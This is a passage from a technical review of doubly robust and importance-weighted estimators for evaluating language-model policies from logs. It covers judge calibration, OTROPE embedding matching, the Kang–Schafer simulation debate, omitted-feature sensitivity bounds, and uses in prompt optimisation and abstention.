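| Doubly robust, stabilised ratios, adjusted for length | Yes | 94.1% |
| New responses, raw judge scores | Yes | 90.9% |
| New responses, calibrated scores, adjusted for length | Yes | 94.4% |

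The estimators that used only the log did no better than guessing. Self-normalised weighting's 95% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time, but they were about 0.7 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Raw judge scores ranked the policies well, but their intervals never contained the true value.

The best doubly robust version did slightly worse than scoring new responses, even though it used the log in addition to the same new responses. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that poor overlap turned the log's contribution into noise. The estimator's design may also explain the result. They fitted no separate outcome model to the text of the prompts and responses. In their correction, the "outcome" is the calibrated judge score, and the "prediction" is the same calibration fitted without part of the data. The two are nearly equal, so the correction could add little information even with perfect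 ratios. The experiment is strong evidence against weighting whole responses, but weaker evidence about a doubly robust estimator with a good outcome model and real labels in its residuals.

Another weakness is that the ground-truth ratings came from GPT-5 instead of people. GPT-5 and the judge come from the same company and received identical instructions, so GPT-5 probably agrees with the judge more than human raters would. This affects how well calibration works, but not the collapse of the ratios.

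### Why a high effective sample size can mislead

The clone should have had a ratio of exactly 1 for every response, and an effective sample size of 100%. It had 26%.

| Policy | ESS, raw ratios | ESS, stabilised ratios | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

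The clone's effective sample size falls because of measurement error, which Landesberg and Narayan attribute to calculations that vary between requests to the service and to rounding errors in the sums. If the errors in the log ratio are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.2 nats over a whole response is enough to cut the effective sample size to about a quarter. For the other policies, 4,961 logged responses gave an effective sample size of only 20 to 35.

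The researchers then stabilised the ratios by replacing each one with a smooth function of the judge's score. They combined an increasing curve, a decreasing curve and a constant to reduce the variance, then rescaled the result to average 1. The effective sample size rose above 80% for every policy, but the ranking hardly improved.

This is possible because the effective sample size measures only how equal the weights are. Setting every weight to 1 gives an effective sample size of 100% but returns the old model's average, which in the three-response example is 0.39 instead of 0.64. Something close to this probably happened here. Without the unhelpful policy, the typical error of stabilised weighting was 0.025, about the same as for calibrated scores of new responses. The ordinary policies had similar true scores, so estimates close to the base model's average were never far wrong, but they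 could not be used to distinguish between the policies.

The effective sample size can be misleadingly high even when it is computed from raw ratios. Suppose the new model writes 99% of its responses in a style that the old model never used, and otherwise behaves exactly like the old model. Every logged ratio is then 0.01. Because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is 100% of the log, although the log contains nothing about 99% of the new model's responses. Checking the average ratio would catch this problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.01.

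Landesberg and Narayan propose a direct check on coverage. It measures how unlikely each response is under the new model, using the average negative log-probability per token. The analyst finds the value that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below, then calculates the share of logged responses that fall below the same value. If the two models are identical, that share should be 90%. Landesberg and Narayan advise against using logs when the share is under 70%, and only the clone passed. They set this threshold for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts.

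The check comes from a lower limit on the standard error of importance weighting:

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the new model's responses that fall in the typical region, set to 0.9, and $\beta$ is the share of logged responses that fall there. $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome noise in that region. The last factor measures how differently the two models spread their responses within the region.

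Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, because it measures only $\beta$. For the premium model, coverage of 19% instead of 90% raises the limit by a factor of 2.2, but the reported total inflation is 24. The modified prompt had better coverage, 49%, but worse inflation, 61. Most of the inflation must therefore come from the last factor. The new model can also assign a fairly high probability to each token of a logged response and still have a very low probability of writing the whole response.

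Measuring the ratios more accurately would not make importance weighting reliable for long responses. In a simulation with exact ratios, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400 tokens when the policies differed moderately or greatly. The error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error from scoring new responses stayed at about 0.01.

### Testing the judge on each new model

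Scoring new responses avoids the ratios but depends on the judge. A calibration learned from the old model's responses may be wrong for a model that writes differently, even if the prompts are the same. If $f$ is the calibrated judge score, the error in the new model's estimated average is exactly the mean residual on its own responses:

$$V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y - f].$$

Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing this by labelling 50 to 200 of the new model's responses, averaging the residuals, and checking whether the average differs from zero. In the Arena data, the clone, premium and modified-prompt policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the calibrated judge rated its misleading answers 31 points too high on average on a 100-point scale. The policy's rank was still correct, but its estimated score was too inaccurate to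 use. Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating the judge for a policy that fails, or reporting no score for it.

They repeated the exercise on programming problems, where unit tests provide an objective measure of correctness. GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 percentage points, and the statistical test detected this too ($p = 0.006$).

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the analyst labels 100 responses. At the stricter significance level that the researchers used for four policies, the test would detect a bias of 0.03 only about 16% of the time, even though many good models differ by less than that. The residuals can also average zero because errors cancel, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones.

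The labels are more useful for correction than for testing, because adding their mean residual to the calibrated average gives the prediction-powered estimate for the new model.

### Matching responses by their embeddings

Sometimes people have labelled only the old model's responses, and the token probabilities are missing too. Xiang and colleagues designed OTROPE for this case. It keeps the doubly robust form but replaces the importance ratios with weights based on similarity between texts. A set of judges gives each response a predicted score $\hat g$, and the estimate is

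$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\text{new response } j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat g(\text{old response } i)\big).$$

The weights come from optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty depends on the distance between the embeddings of two prompt-and-response pairs. Because the weights only have to be non-negative and add up to 1, the total is smallest when each new response's share of the weight goes to the nearest labelled old response. The researchers use a smoothed version that spreads this share over several neighbours.

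Suppose the judges overrate one old response by 0.2 and rate a second one correctly. If nine of ten new responses resemble the first and the tenth resembles the second, the doubly robust estimate subtracts 0.18 from the judges' average score. Prediction-powered inference would weight the two old responses equally and subtract 0.10.

This replaces overlap between exact texts with overlap between embeddings, which is much easier to satisfy. In exchange, OTROPE assumes that the judges' error changes smoothly across the embedding space. If $e$ is the embedding and $\rho(e)$ is the judges' error at that point, some constant $L$ must satisfy

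$$|\rho(e) - \rho(e')| \le L\,\|e - e'\|.$$

The assumption is doubtful when a small change in the text can turn a good answer into a bad one. A correct solution can have almost the same embedding as one with a sign error, and a judge may overlook the error. Similarly, Liu and colleagues trained their own representation of web pages and other observations because texts that differ by one negation can be close in a standard embedding.

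Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if the weights match the distributions under this smoothness condition, or if the judges' predictions become accurate everywhere. This guarantee is weaker than AIPW's, in which the two errors multiply. In the first case, the matching error shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. If $d_0$ is 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many labels. The usual confidence interval is therefore not justified.

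The researchers estimated how often people would prefer a model's responses to those of a pool of opponents. The first two rows of the table use RewardBench 2, a collection of responses with human preferences, and the last two use Arena. The predictions were majority votes of small judges. The entries are average absolute errors in the estimated win rate over 10 repetitions.

| Source of the new responses | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered | OTROPE |
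|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.013 |

OTROPE also had the lowest error in all four cases when the researchers combined the judges with learned weights. The gains are large on Arena but less certain on RewardBench 2, because the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a standard deviation of 0.083 across repetitions.

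Xiang and colleagues also replaced the embeddings with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. Ordinary doubly robust estimation then had a lower error than OTROPE in one of four comparisons. With majority voting and GPT-4 as the new model, the doubly robust error was 0.105 and OTROPE's was 0.114, almost four times OTROPE's error with the original embeddings. Xiang and colleagues call OTROPE reasonably robust to the choice of representation because it was best or tied for best in the other three, but this case suggests that a poor representation can remove nearly all of the benefit.

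None of these comparisons used true importance ratios, because token probabilities were unavailable. The doubly robust estimator instead used ratios estimated from a classifier trained to tell old responses from new ones. The results show that OTROPE can beat a doubly robust estimator that uses these estimated ratios.

### When the choice is among a few actions

The ratios collapse because there are so many possible long responses. If the policy chooses among only a few options, each can appear in the log many times.

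Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used logs this way. Seven students talked to a health coach built on a Qwen3 model and rated 280 of its 350 turns. They kept the text generation fixed and evaluated two decisions per turn: which tool to use (web search, code, email or none) and whether to answer concisely or in detail. Each action was therefore one of eight combinations rather than a whole response.

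The coach's probabilities of choosing each action weren't recorded, so the researchers estimated them from features of the turn and the user. On average, these estimates were off by about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and 5 for the choice of style. The researchers multiplied the ratios for the two choices to get each turn's ratio, then capped it at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns. They used self-normalised weighting for an objective score based mostly on whether tools worked. For the star ratings, they used AIPW with an extra weight to account for turns that users left unrated.

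Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). This ranking depends on how the researchers weighted the parts of the reward. Always using a tool had a worse objective score and worse star ratings on average across all users. It ranked higher only in the total, which gave tool results more weight for users with high health literacy.

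The effects also seemed to vary between people. For users with low health literacy and high confidence, always using a tool reduced the objective score by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. But the seven users were divided into four groups of about two each, so one person's taste could produce this result. The intervals come from resampling conversations, which understates the uncertainty about other users. The estimates also apply to one turn at a time, as Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge, and do not cover how a different choice would have changed the rest of the conversation.

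Researchers can also compute a language model's action probabilities exactly when it chooses from a short list. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a model choose one of 25 combinations of drug dose and fluid volume for each four-hour period of a patient's treatment. They computed the probability of each combination from the few tokens that encode it. A second model estimated the long-term value of sampled actions and chose among them, and the researchers could also compute the probabilities of these final choices exactly. On hospital records, the doubly robust estimate of the resulting policy's value was 0.214 higher than that of an estimated clinician policy, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

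A short list of treatments does not guarantee coverage, as Pei and colleagues note, because doctors may almost never have given some treatments to some kinds of patient. Repeated decisions also bring back the problem of length, because their ratios are multiplied together. Three days of treatment involves 18 decisions, and a ratio of 2 at each gives a product of about 262,000. The model's exact probabilities give only the numerator of each ratio, and ignorability still requires the records to contain whatever information the doctors used to decide.

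### Whether to use the logs

An analyst who can run the new model should run it on the same prompts and have people label a random subset of its responses. This requires no importance ratios, and the labels correct the judge's errors on the new model itself. It is possible in most cases, because an analyst who can compute the new model's probabilities by teacher forcing can usually also generate text with it. The cost is often small, except for the human labels, which would cost far more than a judge's scores. Landesberg and Narayan priced GPT-5 scores for 25,000 responses at $55.

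Logs are worth considering when the analyst cannot collect the outcome again, for example because it depends on users who have left or because an agent's actions would have real consequences. The analyst should first narrow the question to a decision with few options, such as which tool to call, if the narrower question still gives the answer needed. For whole responses, the analyst should score the old model against itself to see how far its ratios are from 1. Before any stabilising, the new model's ratios should average about 1 and have a reasonable effective sample size. Coverage should be above 70%.

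If the ratios fail these checks, the analyst can still use the old labels to predict outcomes for the new model's responses, directly or with OTROPE. That estimate depends on the judges' errors being similar for similar texts, which the analyst can test only by labeling some of the new model's responses.

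## When the fitted models are wrong or text features are missing

AIPW converges to the right answer only if at least one of its nuisance models is correct, and with real text both are usually somewhat wrong. Statisticians began debating how much this matters after a 2007 simulation in which doubly robust estimators performed much worse than plain regression.

### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, estimated the average of an outcome that is missing for half of the units. Estimating the refusal rate under polite wording is the same kind of problem. Each simulated unit has four independent, normally distributed traits, and its outcome is

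$$Y = 210 + 27.4\,z_1 + 13.7\,(z_2 + z_3 + z_4) + \text{noise}.$$

The log-odds of observing the outcome are $-z_1 + 0.5z_2 - 0.25z_3 - 0.1z_4$. The true average outcome is 210, but the observed outcomes average 200.

The analyst sees only distorted versions of the traits, such as $\exp(z_1/2)$, and fits ordinary linear and logistic regressions to them. Both models are wrong but appear to fit well. In one sample of 200, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance and its residual plot showed no obvious problem. Each model's fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

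With samples of 1,000, AIPW was nearly unbiased when either model used the true traits. When both used distorted traits, its average error was −21, twice the error from making no adjustment, while outcome regression's was only −0.84. More data made AIPW worse in this case, since its average error was −5 with samples of 200.

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and traced the worst result to a single unit. The unit's correct weight was about 39, but the fitted propensity made it 17,068, and the estimate was −2,213. Such samples are rare, so the average error depends heavily on how many occur. Robins and colleagues got an average error of −14 from the same design, and Tan (2007), in *Comment*, got −26.

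The earlier simulation by Bang and Robins was much more favorable to doubly robust estimation. Kang and Schafer point out that its fitted propensities stayed between 0.25 and 0.5 in large samples. Its wrong outcome model also had almost no predictive power, so regression could not perform well.

### Which estimators held up

Robins and colleagues suspected that luck or "cherry-picking" had favoured regression. They kept the same data and wrong models but hid the outcomes that had been visible and revealed the ones that had been missing.

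They also tried versions of AIPW that limit the damage from large weights. The normalised version divides the correction by the sum of the weights instead of the number of units. Weighted regression uses the inverse propensities as weights when fitting the outcome model, so it needs no separate correction. The bounded version adjusts the propensity model until the estimate is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so the estimate stays within the range of those outcomes. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 when both models are wrong. The RMSE figures are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

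| Estimator | Original: bias | Original: RMSE | Reversed: bias | Reversed: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | −0.8 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Normalised weighting, no outcome model | 4.8 | 11.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| AIPW | −13.9 | 83.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| AIPW, normalised | −8.0 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Weighted regression | −3.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| AIPW, bounded | −3.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Regression had the smallest error in the original simulation and the largest in the reversed one. Weighted regression and the bounded version did reasonably well in both.

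In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied cherry-picking their simulation. They had designed it to resemble a study of dieting and had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. They explained that the linear model's predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and that these errors happened to cancel among the units with missing outcomes.

An analyst can't count on such luck, as Tan showed by changing one of the four distorted covariates. The outcome model then looked even better, explaining 97% of the variance, but regression's bias went from −0.85 to 2.2. Tan's doubly robust estimator, which sets the strength of the correction from the data, had an RMSE of 1.5 in this version, compared with 2.7 for regression. In the original version, its RMSE was 2.2, which was worse than regression's 1.7.

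Targeted estimators also varied in accuracy. Porter, Gruber and colleagues (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reran the original simulation and got an RMSE of about 18 for AIPW, 5.0 for TMLE and 1.7 for regression. Raising every propensity below 0.025 to that value cut AIPW's error to 5.4 and TMLE's to 4.5. Collaborative TMLE, which tries to include only covariates that help remove bias from the estimate, reached 2.0. All these TMLE results come from a version that keeps predictions within a set range. An older linear version without that limit had an error above 200 before the low propensities were raised.

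No estimator always performs best when both models are wrong. Still, the results are a good reason to avoid AIPW with unchecked weights and to prefer versions whose estimates always stay within the outcome's range.

### Wrong form and missing information

The distorted covariates in Kang and Schafer's simulation still contained all the information in the true traits. The models were wrong only in their functional form, so a flexible learner with enough data could correct them. In Tan's version, Kang and Schafer added a flexible function of the fitted propensity to the regression, and its RMSE fell from 2.7 to 1.3. However, flexibility can cause other problems, such as the poor coverage of TMLE with random forests in the more recent simulations by Smith and colleagues.

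Flexible models can't recover information that the covariates lack. Porter and colleagues also ran a harder simulation in which the analyst's covariates depend on $z_1$ only through its square. The analyst therefore can't distinguish $z_1 = 1$ from $z_1 = -1$, although $z_1$ has the largest influence on both the outcome and whether the outcome is observed. The true average is again 210, and the observed units average 184.4, an error of −25.6.

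With both models fitted to these covariates and the propensities capped, all ten estimators had a bias between −33 and −36, which was worse than with no adjustment. The models' linear form probably contributed, but no learner could recover the sign of $z_1$ from these covariates. When Porter and colleagues fitted the propensity model to the true traits and left the outcome model wrong, TMLE's bias was only 1.0.

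### Two chances that depend on one embedding

The two models in a doubly robust estimator commonly use the same covariates. In *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, for example, both were logistic regressions on one list of patient characteristics. Models that share covariates do not give analysts two separate chances to get the answer right, although double robustness is often described that way. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) notes that if the recorded covariates are insufficient, both models fail and doubly robust estimation does not help.

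With text, the shared covariates are usually an embedding, and nobody knows exactly what it leaves out. Suppose the embedding in the original politeness log encodes the wrong topic for one prompt in ten, whatever the prompt's tone. Even if both nuisance functions are exactly right given the embedding, AIPW converges to −0.184 instead of −0.10, so 43% of the original confounding remains.

Robins and colleagues describe estimators that stay consistent if any one of many models is correct, though with wider intervals. But if all the models use the same embedding, they all lack the information it omits. Their chances of being correct are more independent when they use different sources of information. In this example, if the propensity model uses topics coded by people, AIPW gives −0.10 even if the outcome model uses only the faulty embedding.

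### Isolated effects and what the representation omits

Lin and colleagues give a way to judge how much an omission could matter. They split a text into a focal attribute $w$, such as whether it contains internet slang, and the remaining text $z$. They assume that texts reach readers at random, so that all confounding is within the text. If $\mu(w,z)$ is the average outcome for a text with those two parts, the isolated effect is

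$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P^*}\big[\mu(1,z) - \mu(0,z)\big],$$

where $P^*$ is the chosen distribution of the remaining text.

No dataset is large enough to fit a model to every detail of $z$, so the analyst replaces it with a representation $b$, such as an embedding or a list of word categories. The estimator is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\hat\mu(1,b_j) - \hat\mu(0,b_j)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\gamma_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(w_i,b_i)\big).$$

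The first sum uses texts drawn from $P^*$, and the second uses the texts with observed outcomes. When $P^*$ is the whole corpus, the weight $\hat\gamma$ is $1/\hat e(b)$ for texts with the attribute and $-1/(1-\hat e(b))$ for the others, so the estimator is AIPW with $b$ as the covariates. When $P^*$ covers only texts with the attribute, which make up a share $p$ of the corpus, the corresponding weights are $1/p$ and $-\hat e(b)/[p\,(1-\hat e(b))]$.

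The same representation feeds both models, so an omission affects both. Lin and colleagues adapt a general bound by Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors to limit the resulting bias:

$$|\tau_b - \tau^*| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

Here $\tau_b$ is the value that the estimator approaches when it uses $b$. The analyst can estimate two of the quantities on the right:

- **Fidelity**, $\sigma^2$, is the outcome model's mean squared prediction error.
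- **Overlap**, $\nu^2$, is the mean squared weight.

Lower values are better for both quantities, but a richer representation tends to improve fidelity and worsen overlap. The analyst has to assume values for the other two quantities because they describe the missing features. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining prediction error that the missing features would explain, and $C_D^2$ is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight from including them.

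The robustness value is the size of the estimate divided by $\sigma\nu$. The missing text features could account for the whole estimated effect only if $C_Y C_D$ is at least this large.

### How strong a missing feature must be

In the original politeness log, an analyst who adjusts for topic estimates an effect of −0.10. The mean squared prediction error is 0.1615 and the mean squared weight is 5.33, so

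$$\frac{|\tau_b|}{\sigma\nu} = \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.1615 \times 5.33}} \approx 0.108.$$

In the worst case, a missing feature could remove the effect if it explained 11% of the remaining variation in refusals and raised the mean squared weight by 11%.

Topic provides a benchmark for whether such a feature is plausible. Adding topic to a model that ignores it explains 15% of the remaining variation and raises the mean squared weight by 32%. This gives $C_Y C_D = \sqrt{0.15 \times 0.32} \approx 0.22$, about twice the robustness value, so a second confounder as strong as topic could explain away the whole effect. The bias can also be as large as its bound allows. When the analyst leaves topic out, the bound is 0.194, which is exactly the bias in this log.

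The robustness value is a poor guide for choosing between representations, because confounding can inflate the estimate in its numerator. The analysis that ignores topic gives an estimate of −0.294 and a robustness value of 0.335, three times that of the correct analysis. The robustness value also does not account for sampling error, so the analyst has to consider the confidence interval separately.

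### Amazon reviews and weight-loss drugs

Lin and colleagues first tested the measures on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes. The votes depended on ten word categories from LIWC, a dictionary used in psychology. Each category served in turn as the focal attribute, while the representation contained between two and nine of the others. As more categories were added to the representation, the estimates moved towards the true effects, fidelity improved and overlap worsened. Robustness values also rose, so they tracked accuracy well in this experiment. The experiment favoured the method because the omitted information consisted of known categories and the full representation contained everything that determined the outcome.

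The second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide or semaglutide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and the benchmark effect came from a clinical trial. Lin and colleagues compared word categories, embeddings and seven facts about each writer that GPT-3.5 had extracted from the posts.

The results were much less clear. Every confidence interval contained both the trial's effect and zero. The GPT-3.5 facts and SenteCon-Empath, a set of word categories built on an embedding, had the two highest robustness values. The GPT-3.5 facts gave a conservative estimate, while SenteCon-Empath came closest to the trial. MiniLM, an ordinary embedding, came almost as close but had only a middling robustness value. Some estimates of the mean squared weight were negative, although the true value cannot be. Lin and colleagues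 attribute this to noise. Compressing two of the larger embeddings to 200 numbers improved their overlap and moved both estimates inside the trial's interval.

Lin and colleagues also used deliberate omissions as benchmarks for SenteCon-Empath. They removed categories such as exercise and healing, and in a harsher test they masked drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". An unknown omission as strong as any of these would not have changed the sign of the point estimate, but sampling error alone could have, since the confidence interval included zero.

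### Language models as outcome models

A language model can also supply the outcome predictions. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, do this for experiments on people. One example is a survey experiment on whether arguments about free speech change Americans' opposition to cancel culture. The model receives a participant's characteristics and predicts that person's answer under each treatment.

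H-AIPW computes a standard AIPW estimate with an outcome model fitted to the experimental data, plus one AIPW estimate for each language model's predictions. It then averages these estimates with weights that sum to 1 and minimise the average's estimated variance. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the most precise of the estimates it combines.

Bad predictions, like a biased judge, do not bias the result, because the experimenter knows the probability of each treatment. De Bartolomeis and colleagues prove that the interval is valid in large samples if the predictions are independent of the experimental data. A language model trained on the participants' answers would violate that condition.

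The gain in precision is modest. In tests on subsamples of 75 people from several experiments, H-AIPW needed up to 20% fewer participants than the standard estimator for the same precision. With the same number of participants, its confidence interval would be at most about 11% narrower. Choosing the weights from so few people may also make the interval too narrow.

AIPW can lose this protection when the propensities are estimated too. Suppose a language model predicts that a chatbot refuses 30% of polite prompts on sensitive topics. The true rate in the politeness log is 50%, and the model's other predictions are correct. With the true propensities, AIPW still gives the correct effect of −0.10. If the propensity model leaves out topic and assigns 0.55 to every prompt, AIPW gives −0.144.

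More data may not solve this, because a language model's direct guess of an average outcome does not improve as the log grows. Suppose the guess is off by 0.1, and the propensity error falls from 0.1 with 10,000 prompts to 0.03 with a million. The product of the errors falls from 0.01 to 0.003, but $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The bias therefore grows relative to the standard error, and the confidence intervals become less reliable. Using the guess as one covariate in an outcome model fitted to the log is safer. If the same language model also guesses the propensities, both sets of errors may share a cause, such as an overlooked feature.

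### Checking the fitted models

Held-out loss, the prediction error on unseen data, can't show that a feature is missing from every model. Tan notes that ordinary checks of the outcome model can't detect errors where propensities are near zero, because almost no outcomes are observed there. For the propensity model, a very low loss may indicate poor overlap.

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. If a model assigns a group of prompts a propensity of 0.25, about a quarter of them should be polite. But a model that assigns 0.55 to every prompt in the politeness log is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not use topic.

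Balance checks compare the weighted polite and blunt groups on each covariate. They can't detect imbalance in other features, so it helps to have people code a sample of texts for features the models did not use. With the constant propensity of 0.55, such a check would show that sensitive topics make up 18% of the weighted polite group and 67% of the weighted blunt group.

Kang and Schafer recommend plotting the outcome model's residuals against the fitted propensities. In Tan's version of the simulation, this plot revealed the errors that the high explained variance had hidden. The plot requires some observed outcomes at low propensities, and it can't reveal a feature that both models lack.

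A placebo outcome is one that the treatment could not have affected, such as whether the chatbot refused the same user's request a week earlier. If the adjusted effect of today's politeness on that earlier refusal is not zero, some confounding probably remains. A result near zero is weaker evidence that none remains, because a missing feature may affect today's refusals but not the earlier ones, such as today's topic if users change topics from week to week.

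Robins and colleagues suggest fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then computing the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If a model of either kind is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree apart from sampling error. Larger disagreement among those estimates is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, but agreement does not show that it is right. In the harder simulation by Porter and colleagues, ten estimators agreed to within about two points and were all wrong by more than 33. The analyst should therefore vary the embedding and the hand-coded features as well as the learning method.

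## Published uses on prompts, abstention and training

Researchers have applied doubly robust formulas to choosing prompts, deciding when a model should decline to answer, and training models on human preferences. Whether such a use is sound depends on the treatment, who assigned it, where the nuisance functions came from, and whether there was overlap, so the estimator's name is a poor guide.

### Choosing a prompt for each question

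In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) use debiased machine learning to pick the best prompt for each question. They are concerned that people try some prompts mostly on easy questions, which makes those prompts look better than they are.

1. Run a model on many combinations of question and prompt, and score the answers. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Qwen2.5-14B answered 185 questions under each of 201 prompts, which gave 37,185 scores.
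2. Turn each text into an embedding of 768 numbers, then compress it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the texts differ most. Each MATH prompt becomes 15 coordinates and each question becomes 40.
3. Apply the cross-fitted partially linear estimator, regressing residuals on residuals, with the score as the outcome, the prompt's coordinates as the treatment and the question's coordinates as the covariates. A method based on decision trees lets the slopes vary between questions.
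4. Have a language model write new prompts, and keep those with the highest predicted gain. Three rounds produce 35 candidates for each question.

If $z_t$ holds the coordinates of prompt $t$, $z_0$ those of a simple baseline prompt and $\hat\theta(x)$ the slopes for question $x$, the predicted gain is

$$\hat\tau(x,t) = \hat\theta(x)^\top (z_t - z_0).$$

The table gives the results on MATH, VisEval (drawing charts) and DABench (data analysis). The rank correlations compare predicted gains with actual results on held-out data. The "plain" version predicts scores directly from both embeddings.

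| Benchmark | Rank correlation, plain | Rank correlation, debiased | Accuracy, human prompt | Accuracy, best rival method | Accuracy, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.044 | 0.061 | 88.3% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| VisEval | 0.098 | 0.128 | 50.3% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| DABench | 0.135 | 0.151 | 54.0% | 62.3% | 65.3% |

All the correlations are weak. Without ties, a correlation of 0.061 would mean that about 53% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.151 would mean about 58%. Ties make the true shares somewhat higher. The accuracy gains are also uncertain, because the test sets have only 300, 400 and 90 questions. If pairing is ignored, the interval for the gain over the human prompt is about ±5 points on MATH, ±7 on VisEval and up to ±14 on DABench. Accounting for pairing would probably narrow these intervals, but the published tables don't include any.

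### What adjustment adds to a designed experiment

Chen and colleagues' data contain no confounding, so removing it can't have produced the improvement they attribute to it. Every question was answered under every prompt, so differences in question difficulty can't make one prompt score higher than another. Subtracting a question's expected score lowers every prompt's score on that question by the same amount, so the prompts stay in the same order. The prompt's expected coordinates are also the same for every question, so fitting a model to predict them can only add error.

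Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled which prompts each question received. The adjustment can still help, because the final regression no longer has to learn which questions are hard. This gain in learning efficiency seems to depend on the amount of data. On MATH, the debiased model ranked prompts worse than the plain model with about 22,000 or 26,000 scores, and better with about 29,000 or more.

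The researchers could use the same data to test the method properly by deleting scores until some prompts appeared mostly with easy questions, then checking whether the debiased model still recovered the full-data ranking. The remaining data would resemble the company logs that motivate the method.

Overlap is complete for the stored prompts. Accuracy on VisEval fell as the number of components grew, and overfitting is a more likely cause than the failure of overlap that Chen and colleagues suggested, because keeping more components for each question does not change which prompts it received. Overlap is a concern for the newly written prompts, which may differ from anything in the data. The formula for the predicted gain makes this worse because it is linear in the prompt's coordinates. The search therefore favours prompts far along the best direction, where there may be few stored prompts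 to check the prediction.

### Whether a principal component is a treatment

A researcher can change a prompt's text but can't directly set the fourth principal component of its embedding to 0.3. Many different texts have the same 15 coordinates, and they may affect accuracy differently. The slopes in $\hat\theta(x)$ therefore describe how scores vary along a direction in the embedding space, but they don't specify how to edit a prompt.

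Chen and colleagues tried to interpret the components by having GPT-4o score the VisEval prompts for seven design patterns, such as strict constraints or a particular tone. The highest correlation they quote is 0.179, between the first component and strict constraints, so strictness accounts for only about 3% of the variation in that component. They reasonably call the components "composite latent treatments". A positive slope on the first component would therefore not be evidence that stricter constraints improve the answers.

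To choose between whole prompts, the method needs predictions that hold for new prompts, but it doesn't need interpretable components. The number of distinct prompts limits how well it can learn to make those predictions. The 37,185 MATH scores come from only 201 prompts, built from 116 instructions and 29 sets of examples, and an interval for a slope would have to account for this.

### A score for declining to answer

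Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, use AIPW to decide when a language model should abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. In their method, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention, the model considers a question from several angles, called aspects. For "Who invented the light bulb?", these include official filings and patent disputes. Two copies of the model propose the aspects, criticise them and agree on their weights.

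For each aspect, the model writes two chains of reasoning and then gives four answers, each based on a randomly chosen chain. The "propensity" $\hat p_j$ is the share of the four answers that used chain $j$. The outcome $a_\ell$ is the log-probability of answer $\ell$, and the outcome model $\hat\mu_j$ is the average log-probability of the answers from chain $j$. With $N$ answers, and $c_\ell$ for the chain behind answer $\ell$, the estimate is

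$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \hat p_j\,\hat\mu_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{a_\ell-\hat\mu_{c_\ell}}{\hat p_{c_\ell}}.$$

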